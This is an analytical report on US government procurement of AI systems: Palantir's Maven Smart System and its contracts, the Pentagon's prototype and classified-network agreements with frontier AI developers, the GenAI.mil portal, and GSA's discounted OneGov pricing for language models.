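One army database may list a truck by its serial number, a second by the unit that owns it, and a third by the signal from its radio. A data platform connects to each source and converts the records into common formats. Engineers then map the records onto a shared data model, which Palantir calls an ontology.

The ontology defines types of object, such as trucks, units and airfields. Each type has properties, such as location or fuel level, and links to other objects, so a truck belongs to a unit, which is based at an airfield. For every data source, someone has to decide which column supplies which property and how the software should recognise that two records describe the same truck. The ontology can also include actions, such as reassigning a truck, and rules about who may take them.

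The Maven Smart System applies this to military intelligence and targeting. The fullest public account is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. In 2024 the version at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed the project, said that before such software, people spent 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it.

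Computer-vision models connected to the platform examine drone and satellite images and label possible targets, which appear in yellow boxes on the user's screen. A person checks the labels. The user can then compare the available aircraft or weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the strike, and watch the result, all in the same program.

Large language models connect to Palantir's software through a layer called the Artificial Intelligence Platform, or AIP. In such a system, the software finds the objects relevant to a user's question and passes them to the model, often with a list of tools the model can call. The model returns text or a tool call, and the platform checks the user's permissions before acting on the call. Maven users can build their own assistants this way without writing code. In one example Palantir published, another company's AI system detected objects,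 and a user could then ask about them in plain English.

Commercial customers of AIP can pick a language model from a catalogue. The choice was much narrower on classified networks, where Maven relied on Anthropic's Claude. The Pentagon has since told its contractors to remove Claude. But if an agency replaced the platform itself, it would have to map its data sources again or find a way to transfer the old mappings.

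Other companies can also build on Palantir's platform. When Palantir won its main Maven contract, its head of defence growth said the company would integrate AI from other firms (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). That gives the Pentagon a choice of AI tools. The makers of these tools reach military users through Palantir's software, so more competition among them can make the platform more valuable.

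Maven seems to make targeting much faster. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it with about 20 people to match the performance of a celebrated Iraq war targeting cell that had more than 2,000. CSIS reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, ten times as many as would have been possible before. These figures measure speed and staffing, but they don't show whether the targets were the right ones or give buyers a comparison between Palantir's product and a rival's.

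### The 2016 lawsuit

The Army once wouldn't consider Palantir. In December 2015 it invited bids for a new version of the Distributed Common Ground System, its main system for processing intelligence. It wanted one contractor to develop a new data architecture and integrate the whole system. Palantir objected that the Army didn't need to pay anyone to build a platform, because Palantir already sold a suitable one, called Gotham.

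The objection rested on the Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act of 1994, which requires agencies to buy commercial products "to the maximum extent practicable". Before inviting bids, an agency must research the market and determine whether a commercial product would meet its needs. It must also consider whether modifying a product, or reasonably changing its own requirements, would make one suitable.

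The Army's advisers had leaned towards buying at least part of the system. *Palantir USG, Inc. v. United States* (Federal Circuit, 2018) recounts that in 2014 MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation, recommended combining a commercial platform with cloud services. An Army analysis in July 2015 also supported a mixture of commercial software and new development. But that month the Army concluded that it could not buy the development work as a commercial product, and said without explanation that significant parts of it were not commercially available.

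GAO, which hears protests from losing or excluded bidders, rejected Palantir's complaint in May 2016. Palantir sued on 30 June, and a day later the government formally determined that the product it needed was not a commercial item. In November, the Court of Federal Claims ruled for Palantir in *PALANTIR USG, INC. v. USA* (Horn, 2016) and barred the Army from going ahead with the solicitation. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for such cases, upheld the injunction in September 2018.

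Despite its reputation, the ruling required the Army only to determine whether a commercial product would meet its needs, not to buy Gotham. Still, *Palantir* (2018), an advisory from the law firm Arnold & Porter to its clients, suggested that the ruling might become one of the most significant procurement precedents of the decade. In 2019 Palantir competed against a veteran contractor and won work on the same intelligence system, under an award that could exceed $800 million over ten years, according to MuckRock's *Army names Silicon Valley's data mining company Palantir to lead battlefield intelligence*.

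Before Palantir's lawsuit, the Army had already authorised a contract with a single supplier for the whole development, so Palantir may not have replaced a more competitive system. The Army's senior procurement executive found that competition for individual orders would interrupt the work, raise the price and cause delays. People now make roughly the same arguments for staying with an incumbent platform. The lawsuit made the market more open, at least for companies with a finished product to sell.

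The same preference now helps Palantir expand. In May 2026 the company protested that the Defense Intelligence Agency was breaking the law by refusing to consider a commercial product for its data analytics, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). GAO's *Palantir USG, Inc* (2026) lists a Palantir protest against the agency, apparently this one, as dismissed in August. GAO also dismisses protests when an agency agrees to reconsider, so the dismissal doesn't show who was right.

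### Maven becomes a permanent programme

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to use AI to find objects in drone footage. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over as the main company involved. In May 2024 the Army gave Palantir a five-year contract for the Maven Smart System, worth up to $480 million. The contract covered thousands of users at five of the military's 11 combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations in a region or a field such as transport.

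A year later the Pentagon raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion, citing expected demand. By September 2025 it had obligated $292.7 million under the 2024 contract. Then it began to order Maven through the Army's enterprise agreement instead. In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg told officials to move all Maven contracts to that agreement, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026). The Army had justified the agreement mainly as a way to simplify its own contracts, but the Pentagon now uses it to buy its main AI system for commanders.

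Feinberg also ordered that Maven become a programme of record by the end of September. A programme of record has its own line in the defence budget and a place in the Pentagon's five-year spending plan, so its managers no longer have to find money from year to year. Planned spending on the budget line that pays for Maven was $103 million in fiscal 2025 and $240 million in fiscal 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027* (2026). For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon asked for more than $2 billion, including over $1.5 billion to expand access to Maven. It plans to ask for at least $1.9 billion in each of the four years after that.

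These are requests, and not all of the money would go to Palantir, because the budget line also covers cloud computing and payments to other companies that build applications for Maven. But $1.5 billion is almost three times what the Pentagon had obligated under the Army agreement in its first eight months. If most of that sum reached Palantir every year, orders would hit the $10 billion ceiling long before 2035. The Army would then have to raise the ceiling or hold a competition. When the Pentagon faced the same problem with Maven in 2025, it raised the ceiling.

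More than 100,000 personnel were using Maven by September 2026 (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*), about five times the figure reported in May 2025. NATO allies use it too. Emelia Probasco, a former Navy officer at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks Maven is growing because people like it. Her view is a serious reason not to treat the growth itself as proof of lock-in.

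Probasco was less sure about the new status. In DefenseScoop's *Feinberg's new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as 'the cornerstone' for CJADC2* (2026), she said the status would push the military services to organise training and maintenance, but that Maven had succeeded partly because it had so little structure. CJADC2 is the Pentagon's plan to connect its sensors, weapons and commanders across all the services. A former senior defence official told the same outlet that if Palantir made Maven the main platform for that plan, it "would lock them in for a decade". The official still favoured Feinberg's proposals overall, and thought everything would depend on how the Pentagon carried them out.

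### The August 2026 memo

On 4 August 2026 Feinberg signed a one-page memo with the subject line "Funding Palantir". He told the Pentagon's acquisition chief and comptroller to fund up to $243.9 million of Palantir services through 31 March 2027, and to work with the military departments on funding options for April 2027 to the end of 2028. He wrote that Palantir's work was helping the Pentagon and its main contractors understand delays in producing and maintaining important munitions and the vehicles that deliver them. He didn't name the products or say which budgets would pay for them, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon's nascent BOND program informed Feinberg's new 'Funding Palantir' memo* (2026).

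Feinberg also gave no legal reason for choosing Palantir without competition, as Wakeman (2026) points out in *Pentagon hands Palantir up to $244M in no-bid work*. Stanciuc (2026) adds in *Pentagon memo directs $244m to Palantir with no competition* that he cited no existing contract or contract vehicle.

The purchase may still be legal despite the omission, because a memo of this kind commits no money to a supplier. A contracting officer must first sign a contract or place an order, and any justification belongs with that step. If the officer used the Army's enterprise agreement, the purchase would probably need no new competition, because the Army claimed the only-one-source exception when it set the agreement up. That route would be lawful, but officials would not have to explain why this $243.9 million should go to Palantir. The sum is nearly half of what the Pentagon had obligated under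 the agreement in its first eight months.

An unnamed Pentagon official told DefenseScoop that the memo was "standard practice" and that the department often issued similar ones for other companies. The official linked it to Business Operators for National Defense, a programme that places private-sector executives in military procurement. DefenseScoop asked for examples but received none. Without them, it's hard to tell whether Palantir received special treatment or whether senior leaders now routinely pick suppliers this way.

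### Similar agreements

Moyer said in 2025 that the Army was negotiating 10 to 15 more agreements of this type. The largest to follow was with Anduril. In March 2026 the Army merged more than 120 procurement actions into a five-year contract with an option for five more years and a ceiling of $20 billion (U.S. Army, 2026). Its discounts grow with annual spending. The two ceilings aren't directly comparable because Anduril's contract, unlike Palantir's, covers hardware as well as software, including counter-drone equipment.

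The Army justified both deals in partly identical language, citing "existing data integration with hundreds of Joint and Army systems" as a benefit of each. The claim may be true of both companies, but the repetition suggests standard text more than a separate study of each supplier. If the claim is true, past integration has become a reason for future purchases.

Civilian departments have made smaller agreements with Palantir. The State Department's September 2025 agreement has a ceiling of $410 million. HigherGov lists $35.4 million in obligations under it, and orders that could reach $183.5 million if the department uses every option. In February 2026 the Department of Homeland Security set up a five-year blanket purchase agreement worth up to $1 billion for Palantir's software, according to SiliconANGLE's *DHS awards Palantir up to $1B to deploy AI* (2026).

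Competition statistics can be misleading. The Homeland Security agreement's entry in FPDS (2026), the government's procurement database, lists the extent of competition as "Full and Open Competition", but a later field gives "Only One Source - Other" as the reason for limiting the choice to Palantir. Both can be correct, because the database treats the underlying catalogue contract as competed even when a department then selects one supplier from it. A researcher who used only the first field would count up to $1 billion of single-supplier purchasing as competitive.

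### Savings and dependence

The Army's best argument for the agreement is that it reduces waste. Its chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, said in Defense One's *The Army's giant data deal with Palantir is a harbinger* that different offices had bought large software packages over several years, with uneven results and much added complexity. Moyer asked whether the Army had bought the same thing more than once at different prices. With 75 contracts, it probably had. Even a critic of Palantir could accept that if the Army is going to use its software, one contract with a volume discount is better than 75 without one.

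It is unclear how much the agreement saves. The Army announced no dollar figure with it, and DefenseScoop reports that much of the information about Palantir's military pricing is said to be classified. A fair test would also need to compare what the Army pays Palantir now with what it paid before, and with what competitors would charge for the same work. The first comparison is probably favourable because of the discounts and the removal of reseller fees. But the Army can't learn what competitors would charge by negotiating with one company, however large the discount.

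Critics are concerned about influence as well as price. Virginia Burger, an analyst at the watchdog group Project on Government Oversight, said Maven was now in "as permanent a position as a program can get" at the Pentagon. She urged people to look at the personal ties between Palantir's leaders and the Trump administration, especially those between its chairman, Peter Thiel, and the vice president. Such ties are a good reason to want written justifications, but they don't establish that any award was improper. Palantir won important Army work before this administration took office, and many people who use its software like it.

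The Army has kept its promise about future competition in at least one case. In September 2026 it chose Palantir for a $48.1 million contract to replace nine older systems for managing ammunition. *Army awards Palantir $48.1M to modernize ammo management* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the company beat other bidders in a six-week, three-stage contest. The Army judged bidders partly on their ability to combine data from old systems, which Palantir had already been doing for the Army for years.

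## Pentagon agreements with frontier AI developers

Palantir supplies the software that organises much of the military's data, but the language models that work with that data come from other companies. In 2025 the Pentagon began buying directly from those companies. Its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) signed prototype agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI in June and with Anthropic, Google and xAI in July.

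### The 2025 prototype agreements

All four are other transaction agreements, which are exempt from most procurement rules. CDAO (2025) said the agreements would help the Pentagon develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a task instead of only answering a question. In an example from Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief*, generative AI can suggest a holiday itinerary, while an agent can also book the hotels with the traveller's credit card.

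The Pentagon met the legal conditions for its prototype agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic through the significant involvement of a company that doesn't usually work for it, according to the federal records in HigherGov's *HQ08832590012* and *HQ08832590014*. The records class both companies as large businesses, but they still qualify because the condition concerns a company's history with the Pentagon, not its size.

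The records also list the awards as competed, so the Pentagon could still award production contracts without a new competition. They give the number of bidders as "Not Applicable", so it's hard to judge how much competition there was.

At $200 million each, the agreements also fell below the $500 million threshold for advance notice to Congress, which a single $800 million agreement would have exceeded. There is no sign that officials split the work to avoid giving notice, and having four suppliers is a good idea anyway.

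The Pentagon initially committed about $8 million, or 1% of the $800 million in the headlines. The rest depends on options that it may never use. Award notices from the U.S. Department of Defense show obligations of $1,999,998 each to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. HigherGov's *HQ08832590015* gives the same figure for AIQ Phase, apparently the company through which xAI signed. By the end of March 2026, the Pentagon had extended OpenAI's agreement by a year, to June 2027, and added one dollar to it.

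Researchers can easily miss these sums because USAspending.gov, the government's main public spending site, leaves out other transaction agreements, as Poulson's *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* points out. Poulson also found that Cyber Command, the military's cyberwarfare headquarters, had a $3.5 million contract with OpenAI for training on AI platforms, 75% more than the CDAO had obligated to the company under the much better-known "$200 million" deal.

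### What the companies agreed to deliver

The news site The Intercept sued for the contract documents under the Freedom of Information Act, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and obtained more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. According to its article *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), the companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The possible uses were broad, ranging from logistics and intelligence to warfighting.

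Much of the readable text concerns expertise as well as software. Besides access to their best language models, the companies agreed to provide:

- briefings on how well their models perform, how customers use them and where the technology is heading
- feedback on the Pentagon's strategy for adopting frontier AI
- tabletop exercises, in which their engineers and policy experts work through realistic scenarios with officials
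- forecasts of the risks that their next models might bring

Google was also to run seminars on responsible AI and brief the Pentagon on how America's adversaries use the technology, in classified and unclassified settings.

The agreements also allowed the Pentagon to give the companies test datasets based on military tasks, briefings on operations and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. Anthropic said it would build prototypes "fine-tuned on DOD data", meaning existing models trained further on the Pentagon's own material.

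This access may be worth more to the companies than the initial $2 million. A developer that knows how the military will test a model, and what the military wants next, can prepare for a later contract in ways an outsider can't. The advantage is smaller than it would be with one supplier, because four rivals signed much the same terms. It also depends on how much the Pentagon shared, and the contracts only set out what it was allowed to share.

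The risk forecasts are more controversial. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that such forecasts had so far included little evidence and tended to emphasise risks that suit the companies, such as an AI arms race. She would prefer independent assessments. A supplier that helps define the risks has a conflict of interest, because it can steer the buyer towards its own product. But developers also know things about their unreleased models that no outside assessor can know, so the Pentagon has good reason to ask them, provided that it also asks independent assessors.

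### Options and amendments

The Pentagon can exercise a contract option on its own, but it needs the company's agreement for an amendment that changes the work or the terms. A developer can therefore refuse an amendment, as Anthropic did in early 2026 in a dispute over how the military could use its models.

Amendments can also expand a small prototype. Later versions of the 2025 contracts contain more deliverables than the originals, but the government redacted the descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality.

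The public spending record does little to clarify what the Pentagon paid for OpenAI's expanded work. OpenAI agreed to expanded versions of its contract on 6 and 27 February 2026, but at the end of March HigherGov still showed total obligations of $1,999,999. OpenAI may have taken on the extra work for almost nothing in the hope of a production contract. The Pentagon may also have paid through another contract, or the record may have been incomplete.

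Some of the documents released to The Intercept may be drafts, although it had asked only for final, signed ones. One of them, OpenAI amendment P00003, included a request for models that rarely refuse, which OpenAI says it rejected. According to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), a Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that this was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation and promised the correct one at an unspecified later date. It is safest to treat that amendment as a draft for now. None of the released documents is marked as a draft, so others could be drafts too.

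### GenAI.mil

The prototype agreements involve specialised work with a limited number of military offices. Most Pentagon staff use frontier AI through GenAI.mil, the portal for unclassified work that opened on 9 December 2025. On the first day, a message appeared on their computers reading "I want YOU to use AI". Google's Gemini was the only model available at launch, but officials said Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would follow soon.

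*Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that ChatGPT and Grok went live on the portal on 31 August 2026, almost nine months after Gemini, and that the dispute with Anthropic had ended the plan to add Claude. So although the four developers' agreements had identical ceilings, only Google's model was available to the portal's users for most of its first year.

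By then, the portal had most of those users. It had grown from 1.3 million users in its first five months to almost 1.7 million by 2 July, according to *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026). *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports 1.7 million users when the two new models arrived.

| Date in 2026 | Users so far | Share of the 3 million workforce | Models on the portal |
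|---|---|---|---|
| 1 May | More than 1.3 million | 43% | Gemini |
| 2 July | Almost 1.7 million | 57% | Gemini |
| 31 August | 1.7 million | 57% | Gemini, ChatGPT Mil, Grok for Government |

The portal gained nearly 400,000 users in May and June but hardly any in July and August, unless the Pentagon was repeating its earlier figure. Perhaps most people with a use for it had already tried it.

Many of the 1.7 million people who have signed up for the portal probably don't use it much. The first 1.3 million sent "tens of millions" of prompts in five months, according to Pentagon figures that Warren (2026), a Democratic senator, quoted in a letter to Hegseth. If that means 20 million, the average user sent about three prompts a month. Even 99 million would be only about 15 a month. These averages are rough, because many people joined late and a minority may use the portal all day. Still, they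 suggest that far fewer people depend on a model than have signed up.

The portal's models are cleared for Impact Level 5, so staff can use them with sensitive unclassified information. Typical tasks include filling in travel forms, planning, logistics and contracting. ChatGPT Mil started with chat, file handling, shared projects and custom assistants, and the Pentagon said more features would come. Staff may therefore not have everything a commercial customer gets. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, ChatGPT Mil keeps the Pentagon's data within its own environment and does not use it to train OpenAI's models.

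It isn't clear who pays for the AI on the portal, or how much. HigherGov's *HQ08832590013* lists Google's prototype agreement at $1,999,998, which would be about $1.18 for each of the portal's 1.7 million users. Either the Pentagon buys Gemini for the portal under a different contract, or Google charges very little for it.

Google's head start may not last, because staff can now choose among three models in the same portal and many will already know ChatGPT. An unnamed official told Vincent that the Pentagon was building a system that "prevents AI vendor lock". Each model's share of the prompts over the next year would be a better test of that than the number of models available.

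### Classified networks

Claude became available on classified networks before rival models, largely through Palantir's and Amazon's systems. In early 2026 the Pentagon set out to extend its direct agreements to these networks. Anthropic refused the terms, and the other three developers accepted them.

OpenAI's deal is the only one whose contract papers are public, though they are partly redacted. The deal amended the 2025 prototype agreement and is dated 27 February 2026. This let the Pentagon move from prototypes to use on classified networks without another competition, less than nine months after the original award. Axios reported that the two sides agreed days later to change the surveillance wording again.

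The Pentagon's 1 May announcement listed eight companies, including the three developers that had already accepted its terms. The other five had received no prototype award in 2025.

| Company | What it is best known for in AI | 2025 prototype agreement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT models | Yes |
| Google | Gemini models and cloud services | Yes |
| SpaceX, which now includes xAI | Grok models | Yes, through xAI |
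| Reflection | A start-up developing open-source models | No |
| Nvidia | AI chips | No |
| Microsoft | Cloud services and office software | No |
| Amazon Web Services | Cloud services | No |
| Oracle | Cloud services and databases | No |

The agreements cover secret networks, at Impact Level 6, and "Impact Level 7", which apparently refers to more highly classified systems.

The Pentagon announced almost nothing about the contracts beyond saying that the military would put the technology to "lawful operational use". It did not give prices or say whether the five newcomers had signed other transaction agreements, ordinary contracts or something else. The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* assumes that the other seven companies accepted the same terms of use as OpenAI. That is plausible, and Built In's *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With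 the Pentagon* describes similar language in Google's contract. Google has confirmed that the contract exists but has not discussed it in detail.

In July Warren asked Hegseth for the full text of all eight agreements and an explanation of how the Pentagon had chosen the companies. She asked specifically about Reflection because it had not yet released a model to the public. Without the selection criteria, nobody outside the Pentagon can tell whether Reflection's inclusion was a sensible bet on a new competitor or a favour to a well-connected one.

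OpenAI says it will place engineers with the military, including at combatant commands and in theatres of operation, to help staff set up and use its system. *Our agreement with the Department of War* adds that the engineers will hold security clearances and that OpenAI's safety researchers will also be involved. This arrangement should help the military get better results from the model. It will also give OpenAI detailed knowledge of how the military works, and make its model harder to replace with one whose maker has nobody on site.

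The amendment also has a section called "System Oversight", which the government redacted in full. The Google and xAI documents released so far have no such section. That difference may mean little, because The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' classified-network agreements when it published.

Having eight suppliers gives the Pentagon more bargaining power. Warren suspects that officials are using the new suppliers to press Anthropic to drop its limits on military use. The Pentagon could use competition to negotiate for fewer safeguards as well as lower prices, so having more suppliers would not necessarily make power less concentrated.

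### The Pentagon's weight as a customer

A $200 million ceiling sounds like a large sum, and for most software companies it would be. If the Pentagon spent all of it evenly over two years, each developer would receive $25 million a quarter. Anthropic reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026 in a securities filing, so its share would have been about 0.15% of that:

$25 million ÷ $17,000 million = 0.00147, or about 0.15%

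At that rate of revenue, Anthropic takes in $25 million in a little over three hours and the entire two-year ceiling in about 26 hours. This comparison overstates the Pentagon's spending because it treats the full ceiling as spent. The Pentagon obligated $2 million at signing, which comes to $250,000 a quarter, or roughly 0.0015% of Anthropic's quarterly revenue.

The ceiling was a larger share of revenue when the companies signed. OpenAI's revenue was running at $10 billion a year in June 2025, according to Breaking Defense, so $100 million a year would have been 1% of it. The sums are also small for the Pentagon, which would spend $400 million a year, or 0.04% of its roughly $1 trillion budget, if it used all four agreements in full.

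These figures are good evidence against the version of the concentration argument in which the state controls the leading developers because they need its money. Losing a prototype agreement would not do serious financial damage to a company of this size. Poulson cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic's projected annual revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $19 billion in early March 2026, even as its dispute with the Pentagon came to a head.

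The Pentagon's actual share of a developer's revenue is probably higher than 0.15%, perhaps by a wide margin, because that figure counts only the prototype agreements. It leaves out Claude's use through Palantir and Amazon, OpenAI's work for Cyber Command, whatever the Pentagon pays for GenAI.mil, and the undisclosed sums in the classified-network agreements. A production contract could also be much larger than the prototype agreement that led to it.

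Revenue also doesn't fully measure the Pentagon's influence on AI developers. A company may value the Pentagon as a reference that reassures banks or foreign governments, or for the military expertise it gains from the work. The Pentagon can also affect a developer's other sales through its rules for contractors, even if it buys nothing from the developer.

The Pentagon's money probably matters most to companies that have few other customers. An amount that Anthropic could earn in a day might keep a start-up such as Reflection in business for years. The Pentagon can do little to shrink the largest developers by buying less from them, but it may have a good deal of influence over which smaller ones survive to compete with them.

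## Government-wide discounts for civilian agencies

While the Pentagon was signing its own agreements with AI developers, GSA was negotiating prices that civilian agencies could also use. Its OneGov programme began in April 2025 and had agreements with 20 technology suppliers a year later, according to Washington Technology's *GSA hits one-year mark for OneGov* (2026). After GSA settles the terms, each agency places and pays for its own orders, mostly through the Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic joined in August 2025. Without the catalogue, agencies would ordinarily spend months negotiating their own terms for these products, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Get Approval for Civilian Contracts* (2025).

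GSA describes this as buying directly from the manufacturer, but a reseller often still holds the contract. GSA negotiated with Anthropic for the first discounted version of Claude, but agencies ordered it from Carahsoft, a large government IT distributor and the only company that could sell it. GSA calls the use of resellers a deliberate transition and plans to move more agreements to the manufacturers over time.

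Agencies don't have to buy anything under these agreements, and those that do must still follow the Schedule's ordering rules. GSA says OneGov doesn't limit competition or create lock-in, because agencies choose the product and manufacturers still compete for their business. Mike Horton, formerly the Department of Transportation's acting chief AI officer, told FedScoop that a contract should spell out what a particular agency needs its supplier to do, which is hard to do in a government-wide agreement.

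### The $1 offers

In August 2025 OpenAI offered every federal agency about a year of ChatGPT Enterprise for $1. The price covered an agency's whole staff, and GSA said it included introductory training and 60 days of unlimited use of OpenAI's advanced models. After the 60 days, agencies had to buy credits for heavier use of those models. Carahsoft's *OpenAI ChatGPT Enterprise for Government Procurement through GSA OneGov* also lists extra training and support packages at prices that rose with the number of users. The offer ended on 30 September 2026 regardless of when an agency joined, so one that signed up in July would have had less than three months.

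The offer also left out OpenAI's programming interface, or API, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is offering ChatGPT Enterprise to U.S. government agencies*. An API lets an agency's own software send requests to a model. Without it, a benefits officer could paste a letter into ChatGPT and ask for a summary, but the agency's case system couldn't summarise 50,000 letters overnight. An agency that wanted to build AI into its own systems had to pay for API access separately.

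Anthropic followed within days with its own $1 offer, open to Congress and the courts as well as executive agencies. GSA (2025) said it would put "the most advanced American AI models" in the hands of public servants. However, according to Carahsoft's *OneGov Initiative*, the offer covered only Haiku and Sonnet, not Opus, Anthropic's most capable model line at the time. GSA first gave the price as $1 per agency and later as $1 per user. Even at $1 per user, an agency with 10,000 staff would have paid only $10,000 for the year.

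Google charged even less, offering agencies Gemini for Government for $0.47, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration strikes deal with Google to use AI platform*. xAI then offered Grok for $0.42, and Perplexity, which makes an AI search tool, charged $0.25. At the per-agency prices, a department could have tried all five products for $3.14.

These prices show that several developers were willing to give up a year of revenue to get government staff using their products. The prices are almost no guide to what AI costs to provide, and they drew formal protests.

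### Paying by the token

The two $1 offers have ended. OpenAI and Anthropic now charge by the token, a short piece of text, often a word or part of one, that a language model reads or writes. Longer questions, documents and answers use more tokens and cost more.

OpenAI's new agreement runs for 27 months from 1 October 2026 and gives agencies half off their token use, with no minimum order. According to OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026), the company has also waived its standard licence fee of $15 per user per month, which would save an agency with 10,000 users $1.8 million a year. The token discount applies only to "eligible first-party usage", according to OpenAI's *A new offer for US government organizations*, so an agency that uses the models through another company's product may not get it.

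Anthropic's 40% discount also lasts 27 months and has no minimum. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic gives US governments 40% off Claude in a new GSA deal* that it runs until 31 January 2029. The agreement covers the API as well as the two Claude products in the first offer. Anthropic plans to extend it to purchases through cloud providers.

GSA's price page, as updated on 25 November 2026, lists these offers from AI developers:

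| Product | Price | Until | Who can buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Enterprise (OpenAI) | 50% off tokens | December 2028 | Federal, state, local, territorial and tribal governments |
| Claude Enterprise (Anthropic) | 40% off tokens | January 2029 | Federal, state, local, territorial and tribal governments |
| Gemini for Government (Google) | $0.47 per agency | February 2027 | Federal agencies |
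| Grok for Government (xAI) | $0.42 per agency | March 2027 | Federal agencies |
| Enterprise Pro for Government (Perplexity) | $0.25 per agency | March 2027 | Federal agencies |

Opening the two largest discounts to other levels of government greatly increases the number of possible users. OpenAI says about 23 million public-sector workers can now use its offer. A town with 40 employees gets the same percentage off as the Treasury, so these agreements don't favour large agencies, at least on price.

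Bot Mutiny's *GSA OneGov Agreement With OpenAI* (2026) reports that GSA's summary of the agreement also lists most-favoured pricing, a duty to give GSA data on usage and savings, and a progress check after one year. Most-favoured pricing normally requires a supplier to match the best price it gives a comparable customer. If OpenAI sold the same tokens to an insurance company at 60% off, GSA could ask for 60% off as well, provided the clause treats the insurer as comparable.

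GSA once sought this kind of protection across the whole Schedule and tried to keep it for the life of each contract. Under a 2016 rule, it began to rely instead on reports of what government customers had paid (GSA, 2016). The OpenAI agreement seems to draw on both methods. The usage data may be the more valuable part, because GSA will know before the next negotiation how much agencies use ChatGPT. When hundreds of offices bought separately, the seller knew much more about total demand than any of its customers did.

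None of these terms guarantees a fixed price. GSA calls the pricing "stable", but the published terms set a percentage discount off the list price rather than a price per token. If OpenAI raised its list price by 20%, agencies would pay 20% more, and most-favoured pricing wouldn't protect them if every other customer paid more too.

Usage can vary even more than price. An analyst at the research firm Forrester warned that a few heavy users can account for a disproportionate share of the cost, according to FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026). Gartner, another research firm, blames suppliers for not explaining clearly how they count tokens. Under a flat fee, an agency's budget office could ignore how much staff used a model. Now it has to set limits, and OpenAI has promised usage estimates and spending controls to help.

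### A $1 million bill

Suppose an agency's use of ChatGPT would cost $1 million a year at list price, and that the amount of use never changes.

| Period | Terms | Cost of a year's use |
|---|---|---|
| Until September 2026 | $1 per agency | $1 |
| October 2026 to December 2028 | 50% off | $500,000 |
| From January 2029, if no new discount follows | List price | $1 million |

The agency's bill jumps from $1 to $500,000, even with a 50% discount. It could double in 2029. The licence fee might also return, which would add $360,000 a year if the agency had 2,000 users.

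Over the full 39 months, the agency still pays about 65% less than list price. It pays $1 for the first year and $1,125,000 for the next 27 months, compared with $3.25 million at list price. The $1 offer saves money for an agency that needed ChatGPT anyway, and an agency that found it useless could have left after spending only $1. The offer is risky for an agency that wouldn't have chosen ChatGPT at the normal price but now finds it hard to give up.

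Introductory pricing works for the seller only if enough customers stay. If serving this agency costs OpenAI $300,000 a year (an invented figure, since the real cost isn't public), OpenAI loses that amount in the first year. It then makes $200,000 a year, or $450,000 over the 27 months, and ends up $150,000 ahead.

If OpenAI made the same offer to many agencies like this one, two-thirds of them would have to stay for it to break even by the end of 2028:

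$300,000 ÷ $450,000 = 0.67

If the agencies that stayed doubled their use, only a third would have to stay. A developer therefore has a strong interest in helping staff find more uses for its product, which could explain the free training. But buyers should want training from a supplier anyway, so offering it is weak evidence of the developer's motive.

### Trap or trial

GSA presented the first offers as a trial. Josh Gruenbaum, who ran its purchasing arm in 2025, said that the $1 price involved no long-term commitment. Birgit Smeltzer, who directs its IT products office, told GovExec (2026) that a limited-time offer lets employees use a tool at work and see how it helps them. Carahsoft's purchase guide for ChatGPT likewise says that subscriptions would not renew automatically and that agencies would face no later adjustment charge. An agency could also run several trials at once, since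 the rival products cost very little.

The best-known sceptic is Jessica Tillipman, who leads government procurement law studies at George Washington University. In a March 2026 paper, she argued that the low price makes a purchase look exciting and safe, while the real costs come later. FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* reports that she doesn't think the offers tie agencies to one product technically, but is more worried that staff will build up projects and ways of working they don't want to abandon. She noted that federal purchasing rules warn against below-cost entry prices for this reason, and predicted that "the leverage agencies have today will not survive renewal".

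The first renewals only partly support her view. Agencies' costs rose steeply, as she expected, but GSA still obtained discounts of 40% and 50% with no minimum order, even though many staff already relied on the tools. Google extended its $0.47 price twice, first to mid-November and then to February 2027. Greg Barbaccia, then the federal chief information officer, told FedScoop in December 2025 that he didn't expect the price to stay at $1 but expected suppliers to base it on actual usage. That is roughly what happened with OpenAI and Anthropic, but neither published the cost breakdown Barbaccia had also hoped to see.

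It is harder to say whether the new discounts are good. Big companies negotiate discounts too, and half off the list price may be ordinary for a customer of this size. Anthropic's smaller discount also suggests the government has limited power to make one developer match another's discount.

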